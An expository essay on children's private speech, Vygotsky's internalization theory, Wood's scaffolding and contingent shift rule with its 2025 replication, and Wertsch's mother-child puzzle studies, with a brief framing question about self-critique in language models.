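# Adult Scaffolding, Children's Self-Regulatory Speech and Self-Critique in Language Models

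## What private speech and adult guidance are, and the claim that links them

A four-year-old is doing a jigsaw puzzle with a parent, who says "try the corner first". A few days later the child does the puzzle alone and says the same words aloud before picking up a piece. Psychologists call the second utterance private speech, which is audible speech, including whispers, that a child addresses to no one else. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, saw the two utterances as stages of one process, in which children come to direct themselves with the speech that other people first used to direct them.

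Real private speech is usually messier than this. Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm (1968), in *Private Speech*, recorded a boy of three and a half, David, building with a construction toy while an observer sat at a desk across the room. David announced where the wheels went, decided "we need to start it all over again", asked whether the result wasn't going to be clever, and reminded himself to cover up the motor. Some of this is instruction, some is commentary and some is closer to boasting. We cannot tell from the transcript whether a parent had once said similar things to him, which makes it hard to trace private speech like this back to adult guidance.

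### The basic terms

Private speech usually appears at two or three, as children begin to talk fluently, and is common between three and eight. The review *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) calls it almost universal in development, though children differ widely in how much they produce, and some adults keep the habit. Researchers study it mostly by filming children's spontaneous talk during a task that is a little hard for them. Winsler, in *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years*, warns against confusing private speech with verbal strategies that an experimenter has trained a child to use, a confusion he traces to early Western readers of Vygotsky.

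Inner speech is silent verbal thought, which Vygotsky thought developed out of private speech. It can't be observed directly, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They give adults questionnaires, or interrupt them at random moments and ask what they were thinking. With children, they look for silent lip movements, or block inner speech and see which tasks become harder. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, children took a planning test called the Tower of London, in which they moved rings between pegs to match a pattern. They did worse when they had to use their speech muscles for something else, and tapping a foot did not have the same effect, which suggests they had been planning in words. Silence alone is harder to interpret, since a quiet child may be using inner speech constantly or not at all.

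Self-regulation means directing one's own attention, feelings and actions toward a goal. *The Head-Toes-Knees-Shoulders Revised*, a paper on a behavioural test for young children, gives the example of a pupil who remembers to raise a hand and wait instead of shouting out the answer. Self-control is the part of self-regulation that resists impulses. Executive function is a set of mental skills that self-regulation draws on: holding information in mind, suppressing a ready response and switching between rules. Researchers have often used the two terms interchangeably, as *Examining Additive and Synergistic Relations Between Preschool Self-Regulation and Executive Function Skills* points out, but most now treat executive function as a component of self-regulation.

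Effortful control, a concept from research on temperament, is the ability to suppress a dominant response. It therefore overlaps heavily with executive function, and much of the practical difference is in who measures them. According to *Early Teacher–Child Relationships Promote Self-Regulation Development in Prekindergarten*, researchers typically test executive function directly and ask parents or teachers to rate effortful control. However, *PROTOCOL: Key characteristics of effective preschool-based interventions to promote self-regulation* also lists several tasks for effortful control, including waiting for a snack, walking slowly along a line, and responding to one signal while holding back at another. The choice of measure matters for any study of guidance because, if a mother both guides the child and rates the child's self-control, her view of the child can affect both her guidance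 and her rating.

### How researchers tell private speech from social speech

A child who talks during a puzzle with an adult in the room might be talking to the adult, so researchers need a rule for telling private speech from social speech. The usual rule is to count speech as private if it meets none of the criteria for social speech. For *The relationship between maternal parenting style and self-regulatory private speech content use*, a team in Brisbane filmed 70 children aged three to five as they copied a garden and a house in Duplo bricks. The coders split the talk into utterances, treating a pause of two seconds or more as a break. They counted an utterance as social if it was a turn in a conversation, if it included a name or pronoun, or if the child looked at a person within one second of it or deliberately touched someone, and as private otherwise.

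Rivera Valdez and López Cortés (2024), in *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech*, followed the same logic with 86 preschoolers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala but used different criteria. They counted an utterance as social if the child made eye contact or other contact for at least two seconds while speaking, or if the utterance came less than two seconds after someone else's or referred explicitly to what that person had said. A remark made with a quick glance at the experimenter would therefore be social in the Brisbane study but could be private in the Tlaxcala one. The Mexican children were also told that some children like to talk out loud during the task and that they could do so, while the Brisbane team gave no such prompt. Raw amounts of private speech from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same rules.

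Trained coders apply these rules consistently. In Brisbane, a second coder agreed with the first on 96 per cent of the decisions between private and social speech, and in Tlaxcala on 99 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was .87 in Brisbane and .97 in Tlaxcala. But two coders can apply a rule consistently and still misread the child. While playing with his construction toy, David asked "Do you know why we wanted to do that?" and then answered himself. Kohlberg and his colleagues classified the whole episode as self-guidance mixed with monologue, but under a strict reading of the Brisbane rule, the word "you" would make the question social. Neither choice is obviously wrong because, as Vygotsky would have expected, speech to oneself at this age still has the form of speech to somebody else.

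Coders next judge whether the private speech relates to the task. Rivera Valdez and López Cortés used three levels that the psychologist Laura Berk set out in 1986. Irrelevant speech covers word play, remarks to imaginary characters and feelings about other things. Relevant speech covers descriptions of what the child is doing, self-guiding comments, questions that the child then answers, and feelings about the task. The third level covers task-related murmurs, whispers and lip movements, which Berk treated as outward signs of inner speech. The Brisbane coders divided relevant speech further into planning, monitoring and appraisal. These categories are harder to apply because a remark such as "Try the corner first" could be a plan or an instruction for the move at hand, and a coder has to pick one. Agreement on content fell to 83 per cent, with a kappa of .68.

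The distinction between relevant and irrelevant speech matters because the two can change in opposite directions with age. Kohlberg and colleagues report a 1963 study by Klein, who left children aged three to seven alone with puzzles and drawing tasks. Audible, comprehensible self-talk declined with age (a correlation of −.44), but the task-relevant part of it rose (.38). Someone who counted only the total would have concluded that children were outgrowing the habit. Klein also found that children who finished a puzzle had made more than twice as many task-relevant remarks as those who did not, while the two groups did not differ in irrelevant talk. This suggests that speech helped with the puzzle, but Kohlberg and colleagues caution that a child intent on the puzzle could equally both talk about it and solve it.

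### Vygotsky's law and the zone of proximal development

In 1923, Jean Piaget described children's self-talk, which he called egocentric speech. He thought it was a by-product of young children's inability to take another person's point of view, and he expected real conversation to eventually replace it. Sawyer (2023) recounts in *Can Private Speech and Sociodramatic Play Promote Perspective Taking and Reduce Egocentrism?* that by 1962 Piaget had conceded that Vygotsky was right about its social origins and its usefulness.

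Vygotsky proposed the opposite order, in which speech is social from the start and part of it later turns toward the speaker. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he wrote that a child "begins to converse with himself as he previously conversed with others" (quoted in Sawyer). He thought this self-talk continues after the child learns to converse properly, but goes silent and becomes verbal thought.

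Vygotsky took this to be one case of a general law. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions* (1978), he stated that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, "first, *between* people" and then inside the child. These functions include voluntary attention, logical memory and the forming of concepts, and he held that all of them "originate as actual relations between human individuals". He called this shift internalization, the "internal reconstruction of an external operation".

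Vygotsky's example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and the mother takes the grasping hand to mean that the baby wants it. Only later does the child understand how the movement affects other people and begin to use it for that effect, and the failed grab shrinks into a gesture. The mother gave the movement its meaning by responding to it, without teaching anything, at least not on purpose. So a function can start between two people without one instructing the other, which affects what we can conclude from the law about guidance. Vygotsky also acknowledged how little he could say about the steps in between, writing of internalization that "the barest outline of this process is known".

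Vygotsky's other famous idea, the zone of proximal development, concerns adult guidance more directly. The zone is the distance between the level a child reaches in solving problems alone and the level the child reaches "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers". In *Mind in Society*, Vygotsky (1978) asked readers to imagine two ten-year-olds who both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old when they work alone. An experimenter then helps them by demonstrating a solution, asking leading questions, or starting the problem and letting the child finish. With that help, one child manages problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky concluded that the children differ, even though they would score the same on an ordinary test, because the first has a zone of four years and the second a zone of one year.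 He expected that children would soon be able to do alone what they can now do with help.

The kinds of help on his list, together with spoken directions such as "try the corner first", make a fair working definition of adult guidance. He did not say how much help to give or when to stop. Later researchers did, notably with the rule that a tutor should give more help after a failure and less after a success.

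The definition of the zone also omits private speech and any requirement that the helper be an adult, though readers often read both into it. It concerns problems that a child can solve, and a child might well solve tomorrow's problem without repeating anything the adult said. The help can come from more capable peers, although in another English version of the same essay, *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), the corresponding sentence mentions only adults' help.

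### Three claims

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims. The first is that private speech has social origins. The second is that better adult guidance produces better private speech, meaning more task-relevant speech or an earlier shift to whispers and silence. The third and strongest, the prerequisite claim, is that self-regulatory speech does not develop without adult guidance.

Some evidence for the social origins of private speech does not involve guidance. Vygotsky placed children among companions who were deaf or spoke another language, or had a loud band drown out their talk, and by his account their self-talk declined. If self-talk were in no sense addressed to others, these conditions should have made no difference. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report a more recent finding that three- and four-year-olds commented aloud more during a sorting task when another person was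 in the room. Both findings link private speech to conversation, but neither shows that the conversation had to be with an adult, or that the adult had to be good at helping.

The claim about better guidance therefore needs its own evidence. A child could learn self-direction from ordinary conversation, in which case skilled tutoring might add nothing. To test the claim, researchers have to compare children whose parents or teachers guide them in different ways. Even a clear difference would not show that guidance is a prerequisite, because children who learn faster with better guidance might still have learned without any. Conversely, some guidance might be necessary but a small amount enough, so that differences in its quality among ordinary families would have no measurable effect.

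Testing the prerequisite claim requires children who have had little or no adult guidance. The claim predicts that these children will lack self-regulatory speech, but such children are rare. Nearly all children talk to themselves and nearly all have had some help from adults, so finding the two together in most homes does not test the claim.

Vygotsky came close to claiming that private speech requires adult guidance. In the 2017 translation he writes that teaching calls into being processes which without it "would not arise at all", and he compares a child without teaching to one who never hears speech and so never learns to talk. But the passage is about teaching and mental development in general, so extending it to private speech requires evidence. The translation's editor, Myra Barrs, also explains that the Russian word *obuchenie* is broader than "teaching" and includes what the pupil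 does as well as what the teacher does. The comparison supports the claim less than it seems to, because a child who hears no speech is deprived of language itself, a far greater loss than going without an adult's help with a puzzle.

*Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) compares human inner speech with the reasoning steps that some language models write out before they answer. Developers also train models to criticise and revise their own answers. In one such method, Constitutional AI, the models follow principles that people wrote beforehand. Does a model need guidance from something more capable than itself before its self-criticism is useful, and what does it lose without that guidance?

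## What scaffolding is and whether its central rule works

Vygotsky left open the question of how much help to give a child. The best-known answer grew out of *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), a descriptive study by the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross in which one tutor taught children aged three, four and five to build a pyramid from wooden blocks. Wood, Bruner and Ross gave the name "scaffolding" to help that lets a child finish a task that would be "beyond his unassisted efforts".

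### The pyramid and the tutor's six jobs

Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, describes the puzzle as a pyramid with five square layers, the largest about nine inches across, and a single block on top. The child builds each layer from four blocks by joining two with a peg and a hole so that two half-pegs meet, joining the other two so that two half-holes meet, and then pushing the pairs together. Any peg fits any hole and any layer fits on any other, so there are many wrong ways to build the pyramid, and four-year-olds can't build it without help.

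According to Coggle's *Child psychology topic 4*, a set of anonymous revision notes and therefore a weak source, the five-year-olds in the 1976 study put together more than 75 per cent of their pairs unassisted, the four-year-olds 50 per cent and the three-year-olds 10 per cent. Telling the three-year-olds what to do worked 18 per cent of the time, while showing them worked 40 per cent of the time. Showing also worked better than telling at four and five. If these figures are right, words alone are a poor way to guide a three-year-old through this puzzle, which is a difficulty for any theory in which the adult's words are what the child takes away.

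Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, lists the six jobs that Wood, Bruner and Ross gave the tutor. She recruits the child's interest, for instance by making a neat square out of four blocks so that the child wants to make one too. She reduces the degrees of freedom, meaning the number of things the child must deal with at once. Wood saw mothers do this by resting a hand over a block that the child didn't need yet. The tutor also keeps the child on course, say by asking about the pyramid when the child has started making a train. She marks critical features, perhaps by remarking that a block is too small to go on top. She controls frustration, perhaps by giving the child a step that is sure to work. And she demonstrates, ideally with a tidier version of what the child was already trying to do.

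Stone notes that the 1976 paper does not refer to Vygotsky, although Bruner had written the introduction to the first English translation of *Thought and Language* in 1962 and must have had Vygotsky's ideas in mind. Roy Pea, then a doctoral student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory, recalls in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004) that the group was reading Vygotsky alongside philosophers of language such as Austin and Wittgenstein, mainly to understand how babies come to use words. Stone credits Cazden with first connecting scaffolding to the zone of proximal development in print, in 1979. Bruner later made the connection himself. Maybin, Mercer and Stierer (1992), in *"Scaffolding" Learning in the Classroom*, quote him describing the tutor as "a vicarious form of consciousness" for a learner who cannot yet manage alone.

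By then many readers saw scaffolding as Vygotsky's theory put into practice. But the two had separate origins, so evidence against a particular way of scaffolding is not necessarily evidence against Vygotsky's claim that children's thinking begins in exchanges with other people.

### The contingent shift rule

The rule that made scaffolding famous came from a 1975 study in which Wood and his colleague David Middleton asked mothers to teach their four-year-olds to build the pyramid. The mothers could teach in any way they liked, but they knew the child would later have to build it alone. The researchers sorted each instruction by how much of the next step it left to the child.

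At level 1 the mother gives general encouragement, such as "Now you make something". At level 2 she gives a specific instruction, such as "Get four big blocks". ("Try the corner first", from the jigsaw, would belong here.) At level 3 she also points to the blocks she means. At level 4 she prepares the step, for example by turning two pairs so that the hole faces the peg, and the child only has to push. At level 5 she does the step herself while the child watches.

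The mothers whose children later did well tended to give more help immediately when the child failed, and less help the next time when the child succeeded. This is called the contingent shift rule because the help is contingent on, or depends on, what the child has just done. The finding is only a correlation. A child who listens well and learns fast is also easier to teach by the rule, so the child's ability could explain both the mother's teaching and the result.

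Researchers measure how closely an adult follows the rule by checking each intervention against what came before it and computing the share that follow it. In an invented session, a three-year-old called Ana has just tried to push two blocks together on her own and failed.

| Move | What Ana has just done | What the tutor does next | Level | Obeys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed alone | "Have another go" | 1 | Yes |
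| 2 | Failed: took blocks of different sizes | "Get four big blocks" | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Failed: took three big ones and a small one | Repeats "four big blocks", more slowly | 2 | No |
| 4 | Failed: kept the small one | Points to the missing big block | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Succeeded: swapped the blocks | "Now find two that fit together" | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Failed: joined the wrong sides | Assembles the pair herself | 5 | Yes |
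| 7 | Succeeded: copied it with the other two | Turns the pairs to face each other | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | Succeeded: pushed them together | Lines up blocks for the next layer | 4 | No |
| 9 | Succeeded: joined them | "What comes next?" | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | Failed: reached for a block that was too big | "Find a smaller one" | 2 | Yes |

Eight of the ten moves (80 per cent) follow the rule. Move 3 breaks it because Ana failed and got no more help than before, and move 8 breaks it because she succeeded and got no less. According to Stone, however, the tutor in the 1978 experiment that tested the rule was supposed to go up or down only one level at a time. By that standard, moves 6 (from level 2 to level 5) and 9 (from level 4 to level 1) also break the rule, so only 60 per cent of the moves follow it.

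The score also depends on what the coder counts as a failure. If Ana was still choosing her blocks when the tutor made move 2, she hadn't failed yet, and the extra help broke the rule. Wood raised a harder case in *The Why?*, a 2002 keynote lecture to reading teachers. When a child ignores a suggestion and does something else that is also useful, the tutor can treat this as a failure and give more help with the original step, or help with what the child is now doing. Wood's answer was to follow the child, but he admitted that tutors find it very difficult to change their goal halfway through. The rule doesn't settle the question, because it covers only how much help to give once the tutor knows what the child is failing at.

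### Other kinds of good help

Researchers also measure other qualities of adult help, most of which an adult can show without scaffolding. Sensitivity means noticing a child's signals and responding to them promptly and suitably. A father who comforts a child crying over the block puzzle is being sensitive, but he has not helped the child solve it.

Autonomy support means letting learners make choices and wording instructions so they don't sound like orders. St. Germain et al. (2025), in *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, discuss both in research on learning movements, where the wording can change while the amount of help stays the same. In one reanalysis they cite, the estimated benefit of giving learners choices was 0.034 standard deviations, which is close to zero. A tutor can support a stuck child's autonomy by saying "you decide" without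 helping the child get unstuck, and a tutor who snaps "No. Bigger. That one" may still be following the contingent shift rule perfectly.

Directiveness is the amount of control an adult takes, which is roughly what Wood's five levels measure. A directive parent can still scaffold, because the rule governs how that control changes from one move to the next. Under the rule, taking over a step is correct after the child fails with level 4 help, but not after the child succeeds with level 2 help. Modelling, or showing how something is done, can also be part of scaffolding, but a tutor who only demonstrates is not adjusting to the child. Nor is a teacher who gives plain instruction from a fixed plan, explaining step two whether or not the child has managed step one.

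Correct advice can also come too early. Suppose a mother sees her son pause over the blocks and tells him, accurately, that he needs a smaller one. The timing was good if he was lost, but if he was about to work it out, she has done a part of the task that he could have done himself. An observer with a video recording may not be able to tell which it was.

A parent who finishes the puzzle poses a different problem, because this parent may have followed the rule at every step, giving more help after each failure until the child gave up and the parent put in the last block. But scaffolding also requires fading, the gradual withdrawal of help as the learner improves. Alison's *Scaffolding*, a text from an online course, compares scaffolding to the wooden frame that holds up an arch until the bricks can support themselves. Stone makes a related argument about the 1976 paper, that the tutor was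 meant to change the child's understanding of the task, and a finished tower doesn't prove that this happened. A parent who takes over today could still be scaffolding if they hand back more of the puzzle tomorrow, but not if they take over every time.

The Alison text cites the objection that the comparison with building makes teaching sound one-way, as if the adult puts up a structure and the child merely uses it. Wood thought this was a misreading. He asked his audience to imagine a perfectly contingent tutor working with two children, one quick and one struggling. Someone who watched only the tutor could tell which child was which, because each of the tutor's moves would depend on what the child had just done. That seems right as a description of the ideal, but it doesn't show whether children learn more from such a tutor.

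### The 1978 experiment

To find out, Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton ran an experiment, published in 1978, in which the tutor's method no longer depended on the mother or the child. They assigned 32 three-year-olds to four methods of teaching the pyramid, eight children to each. One group got only demonstrations and another only spoken instructions. In the third, called "swing", the tutor alternated between the most and the least explicit help regardless of how the child was doing. The fourth group got contingent teaching. Each child then tried to build the pyramid alone, and the contingent group did significantly better than the other three.

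The differences were between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations, according to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, an essay on the later replication. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. At 3.25, if scores follow the usual bell curve, the average child in the contingent group would outperform more than 99 per cent of a comparison group. It is hard to believe that a single session of better-fitted help could do this when the other groups were also getting help with the same puzzle.

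Stone adds that the experimenters did not test what the children could do beforehand, so the contingent group may have been better at the start. Random assignment would normally even out such differences, but it does so unreliably with eight children per group.

Other small experiments had similar results. In one by Pacifici and Bearison (1991), which Stone describes, 20 three-year-olds with an experimenter who tutored them contingently improved more on a jigsaw than nine who worked with their mothers. But experimenters and mothers differ in much more than how closely they follow a rule. Day and Cordon (1993) made a cleaner comparison between two groups of 32 eight- or nine-year-olds, who had to work out how a balance scale behaves. The group that got scaffolded instruction learned faster and retained more. In 2002 Wood referred to about 20 studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring,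 which he considered pretty good confirmation.

Still, nobody had repeated the 1978 experiment itself. Wood and his colleagues had moved on to tutoring by computer, according to *Dr. Nienke Smit*, a Utrecht University page about the project that eventually repeated the experiment. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only one attempt, from 2025, in its entry *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*.

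### The 2025 replication

In that attempt, *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four methods, or about 71 children per method instead of eight. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and used the same block puzzle and instructions. According to Hendrick, they worked at 26 locations with several trained tutors, and the people who coded the children's performance did not know which method each child had received.

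The contingent group did no better than the others. Hendrick reports that Smit and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods in the outcome of the child's solo attempt, or in how efficiently or independently the child worked. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compared how well the data fit the hypothesis that the methods differ and the hypothesis that they don't. These gave strong evidence for no difference. On a common scale, "strong" means that the data are at least ten times as probable if the methods don't differ as if they do.

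Neither the replication's tutors nor the original tutor followed the rule perfectly. Smit and colleagues put their tutors' adherence at 68.9 per cent and the 1978 figure at 70 per cent, but Wood's 1986 chapter gives the 1978 figure as about 85 per cent. If Wood's figure is right, the children in the replication got less consistently contingent teaching. That might have reduced a modest effect, but it could hardly have eliminated a difference of more than three standard deviations.

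All 285 children had a tutor, so the experiment also couldn't test whether they could have done as well without help. All four methods may have taught them something about the pyramid. The result does count against the idea that contingent help is better than other help, at least for this puzzle at this age.

### Why the two results differ

Hendrick attributes the 1978 result to chance, because the groups were small. When Smit's team compared the two experiments, the children taught by demonstration, by words or by the swing method had done about equally well in both. Only the eight children taught contingently in 1978 stood out, and they had attempted the task far more often than their counterparts in the replication, perhaps because they happened to be unusually keen.

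If the methods were equally good, drawing eight keen children by luck would almost never produce an effect as large as the smallest one from 1978. For two groups of eight from the same population, the standard error of the difference is about half a standard deviation, compared with about a sixth for groups of 71. The smallest 1978 effect is more than six of those larger standard errors from zero.

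So something else probably contributed, perhaps the tutor's manner. In 1978 a single experimenter taught by all four methods, and she necessarily knew which one she was using. She may have been warmer or more patient with the contingent group while still following her instructions. This is a guess, but it would explain why only one group looks odd. The replication used several tutors, so one tutor's behavior would have affected its results less.

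Another explanation, which Smit suggested to Hendrick, is that three-year-olds may be too young for the rule to help. They often lost attention during the task, their language varied widely, and the older ones did much better than the younger. Contingent teaching assumes that the child keeps trying for the same goal, so that the tutor can see what counts as success. Judging by the 1976 figures, three-year-olds also often do nothing useful with spoken suggestions, which are the first two levels of help. The children who benefited in Day and Cordon's experiment were much older.

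Age may therefore explain why the rule made no difference in the replication, but not why it seemed to work so well in 1978, because those children were also three. Wood replied to Smit that the "ecology of infants" has changed a lot since then. But if today's three-year-olds were less able to learn the puzzle, those in the three comparison groups should have done worse than in 1978, and they did about the same. Wood would have to argue that children have changed in a way that affects only contingent teaching.

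The rule may also be too mechanical. It requires the tutor to respond immediately to each success or failure, but some children need longer to think, and some of those in the replication were shy and slow to begin. It is unclear whether a child who hasn't started yet should count as failing. Hendrick also questions whether the five levels run from less help to more, since a tutor who dictates every move in words may take more control than one who silently points. Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* quotes Smit saying that scaffolding is a matter of timing, dosing and fine-tuning, and that her study does not show that it never works.

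That reading is reasonable, but it may lose what made the contingent shift rule valuable, which is that it was precise enough to test. If scaffolding now means giving the right help at the right moment, and we only know afterwards which moment was right, no experiment could count against it. Anyone defending the broader idea has to say in advance what good timing looks like.

### When to step in

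Wood had run into the problem of timing while programming computer tutors, long before the replication. In his 2002 lecture he treated how much help to give, what to work on next, and whether and when to intervene at all as three separate questions. He said of the last, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore." The commercial programs he looked at intervened after a fixed time or a fixed number of attempts, and he could find no general reason for choosing one number over another.

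Wood and Heather Wood's solution was a program that gave help only when the learner asked for it and adjusted the amount by the contingent shift rule. But children who know less and struggle more are, on average, less likely to ask for help when they need it and less able to use it when they get it. A tutor who waits to be asked will therefore tend to miss the children who most need tutoring.

Timing is an even bigger problem in a classroom, where one teacher can't respond to every failure as it happens. In the Netherlands, 30 social studies teachers taught the same five lessons on the European Union to 768 pupils aged 12 to 15, who worked in small groups. Seventeen of the teachers also learned to find out what a group understood before helping it. The share of their help that followed the rule rose from about 50 per cent to about 80 per cent, while the other teachers' share stayed between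 30 and 40 per cent. But diagnosing a group's problem takes time, and the trained teachers' groups ended up working alone for about ten minutes between visits, up from five.

Overall, pupils did not learn reliably more from teachers who followed the rule more closely, although they liked the help better. On one of the two tests, after the researchers adjusted for how hard the pupils had worked, contingent help went with larger gains when teachers came by rarely, while less contingent help went with larger gains when they came by often. This pattern is consistent with the idea that timing matters as much as amount, but the support is weak because the pattern did not appear on the other test.

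Wood also conceded in 2002 that children meet very little highly contingent tutoring in everyday life, and that some children in his own studies had made extraordinary progress with teaching that was far from ideal. He added that if he were designing a species that depended on collaboration, he wouldn't make it so brittle that it could learn only from near-perfect tutors. He thought contingent help mattered mainly for learners who were struggling. On this view, ordinary and rather clumsy help is enough for most children most of the time.

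Parents, unlike Smit's tutors, guide the same child for years and through thousands of tasks. Even a slight advantage from well-fitted help could add up over that time, and a single session with a stranger would not show it. Skill at building a pyramid is also little evidence of self-control, such as whether the child can wait for a snack a year later. The replication's measures of building don't capture private speech either, so a child who built a poor pyramid could still have gone home repeating "get the big ones first".

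## How guidance from another person could become speech to oneself

A child who later repeats an adult's advice to "get the big ones first" may have learned how to choose blocks, or may have learned only the words. Vygotsky thought that children turn other people's guidance into their own, but he left most of the steps unexplained. The American psychologist James Wertsch tried to explain them in a 1979 article about mothers who helped their preschoolers copy a puzzle.

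### From the mother's questions to the child's

The puzzle is a picture of a truck carrying six coloured squares. A finished truck, the model, sits in front of the mother, and the child has to make a second truck match it. The cargo squares are all the same size, so any square fits in any cargo space, and the pile contains spares. The child can tell which square goes where only by looking at the model.

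Wertsch described four levels, which differ in how much of the task the child understands and directs. Here is how they might sound with an invented boy called Leo.

At the first level, Leo doesn't grasp that his mother's directions have anything to do with copying. She asks, "Where's the purple one on the other truck?" He says "Brrrm!" and drives a purple square across the carpet. He may have looked where she pointed, but he thinks they are playing with trucks.

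At the second level, the child can follow specific directions without understanding their purpose. Only his mother knows why they keep looking at the other truck. "What colour's in the corner of this truck?" she asks, and he says "Purple." She asks him to find a purple one and put it in the same corner of his own truck, and he does both. Then he grabs a red square because it is nearest, although there is no red in the cargo.

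At the third level, she can leave steps out. She asks, "What's next?" and Leo looks at the model, says "White" and takes a white square. If he puts it in the wrong space, "Are you sure?" is enough to make him look again and move it. He can respond to such short questions only if he already knows that his truck has to match the model.

At the fourth level, Leo asks the questions himself. "What's next?" he says to himself, glancing at the model while his mother reads a magazine. "Orange. No, that one's blue." Eventually he stops asking aloud and just looks. The levels describe how a child handles a particular task, so Leo might go back to waiting for instructions on a harder puzzle.

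The hardest part to explain is how a child who merely follows directions comes to see the point of them. Wertsch argued that the child comes to share the adult's view of the task "because she/he carries out the task", rather than understanding it first and then carrying it out (quoted in Saxe, 2008, *Reflections on J.V. Wertsch's 'From Social Interaction to Higher Psychological Processes'*). Leo does what his mother asks and tries to make sense of how her words fit with what he has just done. After looking at the other truck and finding a purple square, then looking again and finding a white one, he can work out that the other truck determines the colour.

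Saxe recalls that many psychologists at the time took Vygotsky to mean that children absorb a copy of what adults know. Wertsch gave the child a more active role, since the mother can get Leo to look at the model but he has to work out why it helps.

### What happened with real mothers and children

In a follow-up experiment, *The Adult-Child Dyad as a Problem-Solving System*, Wertsch, McNamee and colleagues (1980) filmed 18 mother-child pairs working on the truck puzzle. The children were in three age groups of six, with average ages of two years nine months, three years seven months, and four years five months. Each pair had 16 cargo squares for the puzzle's six spaces.

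The researchers recorded every time a child looked at the model and whether the mother had prompted the look. A mother could prompt a look by pointing at the model, mentioning it, or asking a question the child could answer only by looking at it, such as which colour came next. Mothers prompted 76 per cent of looks in the youngest group, 29 per cent in the middle group and 13 per cent in the oldest. Children of all three ages looked about equally often, a little under twice per square, so the older children made more of their looks without prompting.

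Looking was also less useful to the younger children. Before the right square was in place, mothers in the youngest group had to step in again after 96 per cent of prompted looks and 98 per cent of looks that the children had started themselves. In the oldest group, the figures were 33 and 35 per cent. Wertsch and colleagues concluded that the youngest children apparently did not take their mothers' directions as steps toward a goal, which is roughly Leo's position at the second level. But some of them may have understood why they were looking and forgotten the colour on the way to the pile.

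The results fit the four levels, but they don't show a child moving through them. The three age groups contained different children. There was no overall shift toward unprompted looks between the first and second halves of the sessions, although a few children did shift. A twenty-minute session may be too short for an overall shift to appear.

Another problem is that the study counted a look as the child's own whenever the mother had not just prompted it. A mother who sees that her four-year-old can manage will probably stop talking about the model, so the child's looks will count as self-directed even if the child could have managed without her all along. The study therefore shows that older children direct more of the task, but it does not show that their mothers' earlier directions are the reason. It also measured where children looked and did not measure what they said to themselves,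 so the step from the mother's question to the child's private speech remains a hypothesis.

### What might pass from adult to child

Suppose Leo's mother has often asked him "What's next on the other truck?" A week later, he is alone, building a brick house from a picture. At least four things could have passed from her to him, and each would show up differently in his private speech.

| What has passed | What Leo might do with the brick house |
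|---|---|
| Her words | Say "What's next on the other truck?", though there is no truck |
| The question-and-answer form | Say "Which one now? The long one" |
| Her idea of the goal and of an error | Say "No, it's not like the picture" about a brick that fits perfectly well |
| Her sense of when to stop and check | Mutter something, or just glance at the picture, before each new row |

If children mainly take over the adult's words, their private speech should contain the adult's phrases and stay close to the tasks where they heard them. If they take over the question-and-answer form, they should ask and answer questions in their own words, even on unfamiliar tasks. If they take over the goal, they should say more about mismatches with it and object to things the adult would have objected to. If they take over the sense of when to check, the timing of their speech should change more than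 its wording, so researchers who only count utterances would miss the effect.

The words of the guidance are the easiest part to trace, but they may be the least useful on their own. Wertsch and Kazak (2005), in *Intersubjectivity Through the Mastery of Semiotic Means in Teacher-Student Discourse*, borrow an example from the psychologist Ragnar Rommetveit. A woman who knows about cars works out that her carburettor is faulty. Her husband, who doesn't know what a carburettor looks like, takes the car to the garage and reports the fault. The mechanic then knows where to look, even though the husband doesn't understand what he told him.

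Wertsch and Kazak think that learners are often in the husband's position and that being in it helps them. They describe pupils who had 63 plant measurements, ranging from 30 to 255, to organize on a sheet of graph paper. The pupils proposed writing one number in each square. When their group leader asked how many numbers they had to cover from 30 to 255, Jessica said 63, which was the number of plants. After another prompt she correctly said 225, but she showed little sign of knowing why the range mattered. Still, the leader could use the graph paper and the half-understood words to guide the pupils.

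On this view, Leo might repeat "the other truck" before he understands the goal it serves, and come to understand that goal by using the phrase. A researcher who hears a child say "Does it match?" therefore can't assume that the child knows what a match is. Wertsch and Kazak recommend crediting a speaker with no more understanding than the remark requires, which for a repeated phrase is very little.

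### Internalization as dialogue

Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist who studies inner speech, thinks that children internalize the dialogue itself. In *Dialogic Thinking* (2009), a chapter in a book he edited with Winsler and Montero, he argues that language keeps an important feature of conversation when it "gets into the head". Each speaker in a conversation has a perspective, and a child who internalizes conversations becomes able to hold more than one perspective at once. When Leo says "Orange. No, that one's blue", he makes a suggestion and then objects to it, as his mother would have.

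The exchange can later become shorter. Rivera Valdez and López Cortés, who tested the theory in Tlaxcala, illustrate this with a child who loves tacos but whose mother doesn't think they're that good. The thought might begin as a full sentence about both opinions and end as "Love tacos…not that good". The short version still contains both opinions but no longer shows whose they are.

If private speech works like this, it should be related to children's understanding of other minds. The Tlaxcala children saw that a chocolate milk bottle contained water and had to say what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. To answer correctly, a child has to keep in mind both what is true and what the other person believes. An earlier English study found that children of three and four who used more private speech did better on such tasks. The relation disappeared at ages four to five and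 reversed at five to six, perhaps because the more advanced children had already stopped talking to themselves aloud.

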